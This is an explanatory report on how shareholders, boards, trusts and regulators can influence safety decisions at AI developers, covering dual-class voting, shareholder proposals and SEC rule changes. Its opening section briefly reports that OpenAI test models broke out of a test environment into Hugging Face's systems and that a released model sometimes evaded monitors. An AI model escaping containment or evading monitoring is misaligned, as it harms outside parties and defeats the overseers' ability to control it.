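# Shareholder Power and Public Influence over Safety at AI Companies

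## Who makes safety decisions at an AI company, and where could an outsider step in?

Companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, and the people who run those companies decide how to train and test the systems and when to release them. The main American developers are Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX (which owns Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI), Anthropic and OpenAI. All except OpenAI now trade on a stock exchange. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic on November 19, so anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares in the companies that make Grok and Claude.

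A share usually comes with a vote, but that vote may not give the shareholder any influence over safety. Here, a safety decision is a choice about whether, when and with what safeguards a company trains a model, uses it internally or releases it. An outsider is anyone other than a founder, director, executive or employee of the company, and an outside shareholder is an outsider who owns stock. Outsiders can also act through trusts, foundations, courts and governments, and some AI companies have unusual structures meant to give a few outsiders a say.

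OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because the company has published its rules for such decisions. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability, the top rating in its policy on severe risks. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. On September 1 it confirmed the rating. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

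OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists the stronger protections that came with the release and reports that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers pushed it to. Someone weighed that remaining risk and accepted it. OpenAI does not say in the overview who did, though its rules leave little doubt about who has the power to make that decision.

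### Shareholders and directors

Shareholders vote to elect directors, normally once a year, and to approve a few large changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the charter (the company's founding document). The directors, as a board, hire and fire the chief executive and supervise the business. Delaware's corporation statute, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group, puts the business under the board's direction. Shareholders therefore can't simply vote to keep a model off the market. They can put a proposal on the ballot, but it is usually advisory, which means the board may ignore it even if it passes.

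There are decent reasons for this division. A large company has many thousands of shareholders, most of whom know little about its business, and each is free to vote from pure self-interest. Directors owe the company and all its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and deliberate properly, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally won't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal stake, even if it turned out badly. If shareholders sued, a board would probably win whether it had held Astra back for six months at great expense or read the test results and released the model.

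Board elections are therefore the main route for an outside shareholder, but they are slow and indirect. Someone who disliked the Astra release would have to find candidates likely to decide differently, win over the holders of most of the votes and wait for the next annual meeting. OpenAI released the model 27 days after suspecting a Critical rating. Boards also normally nominate their own candidates, few of whom face a rival.

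OpenAI's ordinary shareholders do not have even this route. When the company restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group, and employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Only the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with 26% of the stock, appoints directors, and it can replace them at any time.

SpaceX is a stranger case because the chain of authority at xAI leads up from Musk back to Musk himself. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, he elects a majority of the board through a special class of shares and the remainder through his combined votes. Fortune (2026) reported that he controls the special class and that only its holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director.

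### The chief executive and the safety staff

Boards of large companies meet a few times a year and delegate almost everything. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that contains the Critical rating, sets out how the board delegates decisions about releases.

Staff run automated tests on a new model and write up the results for an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, staff compile another report on the planned safeguards. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones, but it cannot block a release. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designee, who decides whether to release the model and how much remaining risk to accept. The chief executive also appoints the panel's members to one-year terms and can decide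 without consulting them.

The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course. In the 2025 restructuring, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board gained the power to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds, under an agreement with California's attorney general (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). The committee has apparently used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that management had not pushed back. His testimony, reported in a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, is good evidence that someone above management can change the timing of a release. It doesn't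 show which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether the delays made them safer.

Many safety decisions never get that high. Not For Private Gain traces the Hugging Face break-in through a series of choices by staff. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test under way and advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the AI agents crashed an internal server, and on July 7, after a patch, the company resumed its hacking tests. None of these choices was a release decision, and a veto over releases does little about a model that causes harm while still in testing. The public heard about these events only on July 21. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures. It also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has dedicated staff.

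The people who do the testing also depend on management for their jobs and budgets. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The framework is company policy, and OpenAI can rewrite it. In 2025 the company said it expected to update the policy before any model reached the Critical level, but it then gave Astra that rating without updating the framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and called the older policy its foundation. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for violating the narrower document. But, as Not For Private Gain points out, that document omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility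 for judging thresholds and safeguards, so a good part of the chain just described depends on OpenAI choosing to follow it.

Anthropic's chain is harder to trace. A body of financially disinterested trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects a majority of its directors, but Stokel-Walker found that the company's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed for the article, had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) promises the trustees regular briefings and lets them request outside review of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to go ahead partly on the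 ground that its model adds little to the risk other developers already create. This requirement gives outsiders a real place in the chain, but only for decisions that rest on that argument.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation work for the benefit of its shareholders, at least in the long run. Directors of a PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

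This duty is weaker than it sounds. The directors decide how much weight each interest gets. Under the Delaware statute, they satisfy the duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve it, a standard close to the business judgment rule. They also owe no duty to the members of the public whose interests they are weighing. A hospital that lost its records to an AI-assisted attack could not sue Anthropic's directors for balancing those interests badly. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can bring that claim.

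The PBC form does give directors legal cover to give up revenue for the public's sake without pretending that shareholders will gain. A commenter in an online discussion, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, argued that Anthropic's board could fire its chief executive while expecting a massive loss for shareholders, and still win in court if it had weighed both sides through a reasonable process. This is one forum user's reading, but the wording of the statute supports it. An ordinary board can often reach the same result by arguing that a catastrophe would ruin the company, so the PBC form probably matters most when safety costs shareholders money that they will never get back.

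Under a stricter rule, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they make decisions about safety and security. The rule comes from the company's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and a PBC without such an agreement has no equivalent.

### Five tests of leverage

Leverage is the ability to change a safety decision. Whether an outsider has it depends on five things:

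- Information in time. The outsider has to hear about a decision while it is still open. Anthropic's charter gives the trustees advance notice of certain key board actions, according to an account from before the listing, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*; the public had two days between Astra's confirmed rating and its release.
- A power that binds. The SSC can halt a release, while a board can ignore a shareholder proposal that wins.
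- A motive to use the power for safety. An investor who profits from Astra's sales and would bear only a sliver of the damage from a cyberattack has some reason to prefer speed. Anthropic set up its trust to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains.
- Independence from management. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sits on the Foundation board that has the power to replace his company's directors, and most of his colleagues there sit on the company's board too. Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation added to its board and to the SSC in September 2026, is only a non-voting observer at the company.
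- Security against being overridden or removed. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving.

An outsider who lacks either timely information or formal power may be unable to influence a safety decision. A trustee with a veto can't use it to stop a model's release if they learn of the model only afterward, and a well-informed shareholder without votes can only complain or sell their shares.

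The 2023 episode is the most instructive of these examples, although people still dispute its cause. Fortune (2026) says the board reportedly acted partly over safety concerns, while an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. On either account, the directors had a clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive but lost to employees and investors who had no formal say. The tests therefore have to cover informal power as well as the powers the charter grants.

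A person could also pass all five tests and still use the position badly. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, which kept an independent board after Unilever bought it. That board's decision in 2021 to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory led seven US states to divest almost $1 billion of pension holdings in Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried called the arrangement ill-considered, because Unilever could not easily remove the people responsible. The same objection applies to any trustee or committee with a secure veto over AI models, because the security that protects them from commercial pressure also makes them hard to remove if their judgment is poor.

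### Who controls the main developers

Founders hold most of the general votes at four of the seven companies in the table. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares, as the reporter Cory Weinberg notes, and Musk had 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX before it listed, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon give each share one vote, and no one is close to holding a majority at either. Whoever holds most of the votes normally picks most of the directors. At Anthropic, the founders control general shareholder votes, but the trust fills four of the seven board seats.

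| Developer | Listed or private (December 2026) | Who holds most votes | Who elects most directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Listed | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together | Page and Brin |
| Meta | Listed | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
| Microsoft | Listed | No single holder or group | Shareholders at large |
| Amazon | Listed | No single holder or group | Shareholders at large |
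| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed since June 2026 | Elon Musk | Musk |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | Its seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company (50.1%) | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven) |
| OpenAI | Private | No majority owner; the OpenAI Foundation alone votes on directors | OpenAI Foundation (all) |

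## How do dual-class shares decide a vote before it is held?

The founders who control Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all own less than half of their companies' stock. They keep control through dual-class shares, where one class of stock carries more votes per share than another. The founders' shares carry ten votes each, while the shares the public buys carry one or none. Once a company's charter sets these numbers, anyone can work out who will win a vote before the meeting.

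### The arithmetic

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *e* of a company's voting stock, all of it in shares that carry *k* votes each, while every other share carries one vote. If the voting stock adds up to 1, the founder has *ke* votes and everyone else has 1 − *e*. The founder's fraction of the total is therefore:

*ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*)

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *e* of a company's stock in shares with *k* votes each, and every other share has one vote. The founder has a majority when *ke* is larger than 1 − *e*, or equivalently when *e* is larger than 1/(*k* + 1). With ordinary shares, *k* is 1 and the founder needs more than half of the stock. With ten-vote shares, the founder needs just over one-eleventh, or 9.1%, to win even if the owners of the other 90.9% all vote against.

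In April 2026, for example, Alphabet had 835.8 million Class B shares with ten votes each and 5,823.7 million Class A shares with one vote each, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Class B made up 12.55% of the voting stock, so the formula gives it 1.255 / (1.255 + 0.8745), or 58.9%, of the votes.

Page and Brin own most of the Class B stock and have 52.7% of all votes between them. As long as they vote together, a proposal they oppose can't get more than 47.3%, even if every other shareholder supports it. But Page has only 27.4% and Brin 25.3%, so if they disagreed, outside shareholders could decide the result.

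Issuing new shares normally dilutes a founder's votes. Alphabet would have to issue about 2.5 billion more Class A shares, over 40% more than it has now, to bring Class B below half of the vote. It avoids this dilution by paying employees in Class C shares, which carry a stake in the company's profits but no votes, so it can issue any number of them without changing Class B's share of the vote. Alphabet had 5.456 billion Class C shares in April, nearly as many as Class A. If each carried one vote, Class B's share of the vote would drop to 42.6%.

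### Meta and SpaceX

Zuckerberg can decide a shareholder vote at Meta on his own. Shareholders who want equal voting there say he holds more than 61% of the votes and a 14% economic interest, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an entry in the investor network PRI's database of shareholder proposals. These figures are consistent, since holding 14% of the stock in ten-vote shares, with the rest in one-vote shares, gives 61.9% of the votes.

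Musk has an even larger majority. SpaceX's final prospectus put his share of the votes after the offering at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the underwriting banks used their option to buy extra shares, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), a survey by two finance professors, reports that the banks did use the option and puts Musk's economic stake at about 42%.

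Some of those votes come from shares that Musk has not yet earned. In January 2026 the board granted him 1 billion Class B shares that he will own outright only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people. Another 300 million depend on market value and on data centres in space (Ervine 2026, *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal*). He can already vote all 1.3 billion shares, which carry about a fifth of the company's votes, based on the share counts in SpaceX's June 3 filing.

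SpaceX could not realistically dilute Musk below a majority either. If it issued every Class A share its charter authorises and he bought none, he would still have about 57% of the votes.

Musk would keep control even if he lost that majority. As long as a single Class B share exists, Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five of the present eight. Musk holds 91.6% of Class B, and only Class B holders can remove him. A Class B share generally turns into a one-vote Class A share when its owner sells it, so selling shrinks the class. If Musk sold every Class B share he owns outright, the unearned shares alone would still give him roughly 73% of the remaining class. He would have to stay employed to keep those shares, but he would have enough votes to decide that himself.

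### Exemptions and sunsets

Nasdaq also has looser rules for a company in which one shareholder holds more than half the votes for directors. This "controlled company" does not have to have a majority of independent directors, or let independent directors decide executive pay and choose board candidates.

SpaceX uses some of these exemptions. Antonio Gracias, whose investment firm owns a large stake, sits on the committee that oversees pay and nominations, although SpaceX does not count him as independent. It does count five of its eight directors as independent, including Ira Ehrenpreis, who serves with Musk on Tesla's board. The exchange's definition of independence therefore allows close ties to the founder.

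The exemptions probably matter less for AI safety than the votes do. The exempted rules cover pay and nominations, and a company could follow all of them without asking any director to oversee its models. SpaceX's filing sets up an audit committee and a pay and nominations committee, but no committee for AI safety.

A time-based sunset, which turns high-vote shares into ordinary ones a fixed number of years after the listing, would do more. The theory is that a founder's judgment may be worth protecting while a company is young, but not forever. Shareholders at Alphabet and Meta have proposed phasing out unequal votes within seven years. A sunset can also depend on an event. Anthropic's founder share expires if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in the company that holds the share, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows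 ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

SpaceX's charter sets no time limit on the extra votes attached to Class B shares. It also lets holders pass these shares to relatives and certain trusts without losing the extra votes, so Musk's heirs could inherit his control.

The effect of a sunset, which ends the founder's extra votes per share, depends on how much stock the founder owns. At Meta, equal voting would cut Zuckerberg's share of the votes from about 61% to about 14%, giving outside shareholders a real chance of electing directors. At SpaceX, it would cut Musk's share from 82% to roughly 46%, counting his unearned shares, and 46% is often enough to win when some shareholders don't vote. Outside shareholders there would probably still need Musk's support to elect directors, and they would also need to end Class B's separate right to choose most of the board.

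### The letters to SpaceX

Investors have the best chance of changing dual-class terms before a company lists, while it still wants their money. Afterwards, they need the consent of the controlling shareholder, whose power they want to reduce. Some of the largest American pension funds therefore wrote to SpaceX in the weeks before its listing.

The first letter came on May 13, 2026, from Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, and Marcie Frost, chief executive of CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund. Together they spoke for more than $1 trillion in assets. SpaceX had not yet published its plans, so Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), in *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, worked from press reports. They asked for:

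- one vote per share, or a sunset of no more than seven years;
- an end to any rule that made removing the chief executive or chair depend on that person's own consent;
- a mostly independent board, independent committees, and different people as chief executive and chair;
- approval by independent directors and outside shareholders of major deals with Musk's other companies;
- the removal of two limits on shareholder lawsuits.

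The funds were defending shareholders' rights in general. None of their requests concerned how SpaceX tests or releases AI models, although it had owned xAI since February. A board that answered to shareholders might still have paid more attention to Grok's safety.

Levine said the letter got no answer (Raimonde, Schwartzkopff and Marsh, 2026, *NYC Pensions Boss Says SpaceX's Disregard for Shareholders Has 'No Precedent'*). The plans SpaceX published on May 20 contained every provision the letter had criticised, according to Tully (2026) in *'It's crazy': SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*.

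The Council of Institutional Investors, whose member funds manage about $5.2 trillion, sent a second letter on June 9, three days before trading began. Levine and DiNapoli signed again, along with several state treasurers and representatives of other pension funds. The letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), repeated the call for equal votes or a seven-year sunset, which shareholders could extend only if each class agreed. It also asked for a substantially independent board.

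SpaceX kept the main terms. Its June 3 filing, three weeks after the first letter, still included the permanent ten-vote shares, the removal clause and the limits on lawsuits. The final prospectus of June 12 kept the ten-vote shares and Musk's 82%. The nearest thing to a concession is that most of the board is independent by Nasdaq's definition. But Musk remained both chief executive and chairman, and there is no sign that the letter influenced who became a director.

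The pension funds had little to bargain with because many of them were going to buy the shares anyway. Much of their money is in index funds, which hold every company on a given list, and the May letter itself described SpaceX as nearly certain to enter the major indexes eventually. Nasdaq had already changed its rules so that SpaceX could join the Nasdaq 100 sooner. Levine told Raimonde and her colleagues that excluding SpaceX would be "very complicated" because his funds had never divested from a single company.

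A few investors refused to take part in SpaceX's offering. AkademikerPension, a Danish fund, announced that it would not buy shares in the offering and would exclude the company from its index investments. A refusal on that scale could not change the terms, because the fund has $25 billion in total assets, while SpaceX raised more than $85 billion and investors wanted more shares than it was selling.

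### Why investors accept fewer votes

SpaceX's structure is extreme, but unequal voting is now common among new listings. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, finds that 37 of the 90 operating companies that listed in the US in 2025 (41%) had more than one class of stock, compared with 10% of those that have listed since 1980 (*Initial Public Offerings*, 2026). Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. Adams and Ferreira, using a narrower sample, find a similar rise, from about 10% in 2000 to 35% in 2025, mostly among founder-led technology companies backed by venture capital.

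Buyers of these shares have often done well. Ritter compares the returns over the first three years after listing, and also measures each company against others of similar size and valuation:

| Companies that listed in 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Difference from similar companies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 |
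| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 |
| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 |

Nearly all of the advantage is in technology, but this doesn't show that founder control caused it. Investors may tolerate weak voting rights only when a company already looks exceptional, in which case companies have dual-class shares because they were already strong. Timing also matters, because on Ritter's counts almost a fifth of the single-class technology companies went public in 1999 and 2000, around the peak of the dot-com bubble, compared with about an eighth of the dual-class ones. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder stays in control for decades.

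Adams and Ferreira surveyed the research on dual-class shares and company value in 2008 and again in 2026, and found it inconclusive both times. The research therefore doesn't establish whether accepting fewer votes at SpaceX is a good or bad deal for an investor, which may help explain why so few refused.

### Does founder control make safety better or worse?

The business case for founder control is that it allows slow, expensive projects. In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) argue that critics have misread the classic 1932 book on the subject by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means. They say Berle and Means feared companies with millions of powerless shareholders, where a hired manager with no stock could do as he liked. On this view, a founder with a large stake and most of the votes provides the shareholder control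 those companies lacked. They point to Warren Buffett and to Alphabet's founders, who used their voting power to fund projects that took a decade to pay off.

The same argument can apply to safety. Suppose Alphabet found a dangerous ability in a new model and held the model back for six months while a competitor took its customers. At a company with one vote per share, a hedge fund could buy a small stake, accuse the directors of wasting the company's lead and try to replace them. At Alphabet, that campaign would fail unless Page or Brin joined it. Courts probably wouldn't overturn the directors' decision in either case, so founder control adds only protection from being voted out. I expect this to matter most when caution is expensive and its benefits are hard to prove.

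Dual-class shares protect a careless founder as much as a careful one. Adams and Ferreira make this point about business judgment in general, arguing that visionary executives can be wrong and that a structure that shields good executives also shields bad ones. If Musk released a version of Grok against the advice of his own safety staff, neither the other shareholders nor the directors could remove him.

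Some economists think dual-class shares can make it easier to replace a founder. To take over an ordinary company, a buyer has to acquire much of its stock, and the founder, who knows more about what the stock is worth, can hold out for too high a price. If a small block of shares carries control, the buyer needs fewer shares and the two sides have less to bargain over. Adams and Ferreira also find no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than others. But the theory doesn't fit SpaceX well, because Musk's shares would generally lose their extra votes when he sold them, so a buyer could not get his control simply by buying them.

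Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has resisted impatient investors, though not for the sake of safety. According to shareholders who want equal voting at Meta, its market value fell by $214 billion in October 2025 after its spending on AI alarmed investors. Those investors wanted restraint, if only for financial reasons, and Zuckerberg had the votes to ignore them. Founder control protects whatever the founder wants to do, and the founders of AI companies often want to build faster.

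At xAI, pressure over weak safeguards came from outside the shareholder base. People used Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, and in January 2026 California's attorney general opened an investigation. xAI has since added some restrictions. Investors knew about the episode when they rushed to buy SpaceX shares five months after the investigation opened.

Better evidence would come from comparing how dual-class and single-class companies treat people who are neither shareholders nor customers, for example by looking at the companies' accidents, pollution or legal violations. The empirical studies that Adams and Ferreira review focus mainly on company value, the rise in dual-class listings and chief executive turnover. Ritter's data on returns can't substitute for this comparison, because a company can earn more for its shareholders by leaving other people to bear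 the harm its products cause. Comparing the AI developers themselves wouldn't settle much either, because Microsoft and Amazon, which have no controlling shareholder, differ from Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX in too many other ways.

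## What have shareholders asked of AI companies, and what came of it?

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder can still put an advisory proposal to a shareholder vote. Shareholders of the large American developers have voted on proposals about AI every year since 2023. Most of the proposals have asked for reports on subjects such as misinformation, training data and energy use, and none has passed.

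### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Before its annual meeting, a listed company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which describes each item on the ballot and lets them vote without attending. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, requires the company to include proposals from shareholders who have held at least $2,000 of its stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one.

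The rule also lets a company refuse a new proposal on a subject shareholders have already voted on, if the last vote was within the past three years and support was too low. The minimum support is 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% if twice, and 25% if three or more times.

A company can also exclude a proposal if it has already done what the shareholders are asking for, or if the subject is "ordinary business" that belongs to management. Major policy questions are an exception, but a proposal to make Alphabet delay a particular model would probably still count as ordinary business. This is partly why shareholders ask for reports and committees instead of trying to make such decisions themselves.

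A company that wants to leave a shareholder's proposal out of its proxy statement must tell the SEC and the shareholder at least 80 days before it files the final version. Until late 2025, the company would normally also ask the SEC's staff for a "no-action letter" stating that they would not recommend enforcement if it left the proposal out. The letters are not binding, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) says they played a key practical role in determining which proposals reached a vote.

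### The SEC steps back

On November 17, 2025, the staff announced that they would stop answering almost all of these requests. They made an exception for proposals that state law treats as an improper subject for a shareholder vote, but the SEC received no requests on that ground all season (SEC, 2026). The staff dropped the exception in August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). By then, SEC chairman Paul Atkins had called the season a "proof of concept" for resolving disputes without the staff, as the law firm Debevoise reports in *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026).

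Companies filed over 100 fewer exclusion notices than the season before, and shareholders filed about 20% fewer proposals, according to *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty*. But companies disproportionately excluded new and revised proposals, which is a bad sign for anyone who wants to ask about a danger that shareholders have never voted on.

Review by SEC staff had kept some shareholder proposals on Amazon's ballot. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed with Amazon on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote over the company's objection. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

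Shareholders can still sue when a company excludes their proposal, and more of them now do. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counts five such lawsuits in a single month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. A lawsuit costs far more than a letter to the SEC, so suing probably suits a city pension fund better than someone with $2,000 of stock.

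Shareholders can also vote against the directors responsible. The investment group SOC, Oxfam America and others urged shareholders to oppose four Amazon directors over the excluded proposals, according to PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)* (2026). All four kept their seats. Rubinstein drew the most opposition of any director, at 10%, while the chief executive, Andy Jassy, drew less than 1%, according to the vote totals in Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026).

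On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. The SEC (2026) argues that the rule exceeds its legal authority and has discouraged states from writing their own rules. It estimates that abolishing the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year. In *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points against the plan, McRitchie (2026) objects that this estimate puts no dollar value on any of the rule's benefits. The comment period closed on November 20, and the SEC could hold a final vote before the 2027 proxy season.

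Abolition would leave the matter to state law and company bylaws, and boards can often change bylaws without asking shareholders. No state now requires companies to publish these proposals, according to Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets listed companies refuse proposals from anyone who doesn't hold at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes.

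### A vote of 49,093 to 7.9 billion

A vote at Amazon's May 2026 meeting suggests how proposals might fare without Rule 14a-8. A shareholder used the company's bylaws instead of the rule to propose an AI advisory council focused on workers. Amazon counted 49,093 votes for it and about 7.9 billion against.

The council was probably not on the card most shareholders used to vote, so Amazon's management cast their votes for them. Only 905 votes were abstentions, compared with 45.6 million on a proposal for an independent chair at the same meeting, and millions of investors making their own choices would hardly be so uniform. Glass Lewis is therefore probably mistaken to treat the result as a sign that investors are reluctant to override the board.

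A company sometimes can't use the votes it holds for absent shareholders against a proposal it has left out of its proxy materials. The SEC's proposed *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) would relax that limit, though each shareholder could withhold permission. McRitchie says withholding it would require ticking a box, so silence would count as consent.

### What the proposals asked for

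The first of the big AI votes concerned misinformation. In December 2023, Krist Novoselic, the former Nirvana bassist, presented a proposal at Microsoft's annual meeting and accused the company of releasing generative AI without proper guardrails. The proposal got 21% of the vote. The activist investor Arjuna Capital led that proposal and similar ones at Meta and Alphabet in 2024, according to *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (Goldman, 2024).

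Novoselic spoke about the rush to market, but the proposals were much milder. The proposal at Meta was for a report, within a year of the meeting, on the risks of AI-generated misinformation and the company's plans to reduce them. Meta could leave out anything proprietary or legally privileged. Its board replied that existing work on responsible AI made the report unnecessary, and Alphabet's board said much the same.

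Glass Lewis finds that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, when the number of such proposals reached double digits for the first time.

The drop in 2026 probably reflects new, less popular proposals more than a change in shareholders' views. Support for repeated proposals barely changed. At Amazon, support for a report on how data centres affect the company's climate targets fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. Support for a proposal about the data used to train AI rose from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and fell from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet. The larger fall between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain this way, and it came as the biggest fund managers were reducing their support for environmental and social proposals.

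The latest completed annual meetings at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had 21 shareholder proposals in total. About a dozen concerned AI or the data centres that run it, but none of the 21 was about catastrophic risk, tests for dangerous abilities or the conditions for releasing a model. The AI proposals that Glass Lewis describes at Meta in 2026 were about training data and energy.

The proposal closest to addressing safety came from the United Church of Canada's pension plan, which asked Alphabet's board to make its audit committee formally responsible for overseeing how the company develops and deploys AI, including whether it follows its own AI policies. The full text, in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, is mainly about users' human rights, but a committee with that duty could still have asked why the company was releasing a model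 its testers had doubts about.

### Alphabet's vote, with and without the founders

On June 5, 2026, Alphabet's shareholders elected all ten of the board's candidates, with between 85.0% and 98.9% support. They also approved the auditor (96.2%), more non-voting stock for employees (90.3%) and executive pay (80.8%). They rejected all ten shareholder proposals, all of which the board had opposed.

Page and Brin's majority makes the official result a poor guide to what other shareholders think. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* takes the totals from the company's filing and estimates the result without the ten-vote Class B shares:

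| Shareholder proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Official support | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Climate goals and data-centre energy | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Report on data privacy | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
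| Report on US immigration policy | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Report on politicised content moderation | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Report on viewpoint diversity | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The recount assumes that every Class B share voted with the board. If a proposal got *F* votes in favour out of *V* votes in total, and Class B has *B* votes, the support among everyone else is:

*F* / (*V* − *B*)

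For the data proposal, *F* was 1.51 billion, *V* was 12.37 billion and *B* was 8.36 billion. Removing Class B leaves about 4.01 billion votes, and 1.51 billion is 37.6% of that. The same subtraction applies to every shareholder proposal, so each estimate is about 3.1 times the official figure. A proposal therefore needed 16.2% in the official count to have a majority without Class B.

No AI proposal reached 16.2%, so none would have passed even without the Class B shares. This conclusion is safer than the individual estimates, because the table overstates other shareholders' support if some Class B holders supported a proposal or didn't vote. Removing Class B entirely also favors the proposals more than giving every share one vote would. If Class B shares had carried one vote each, all cast against, the data proposal would have received about 31%.

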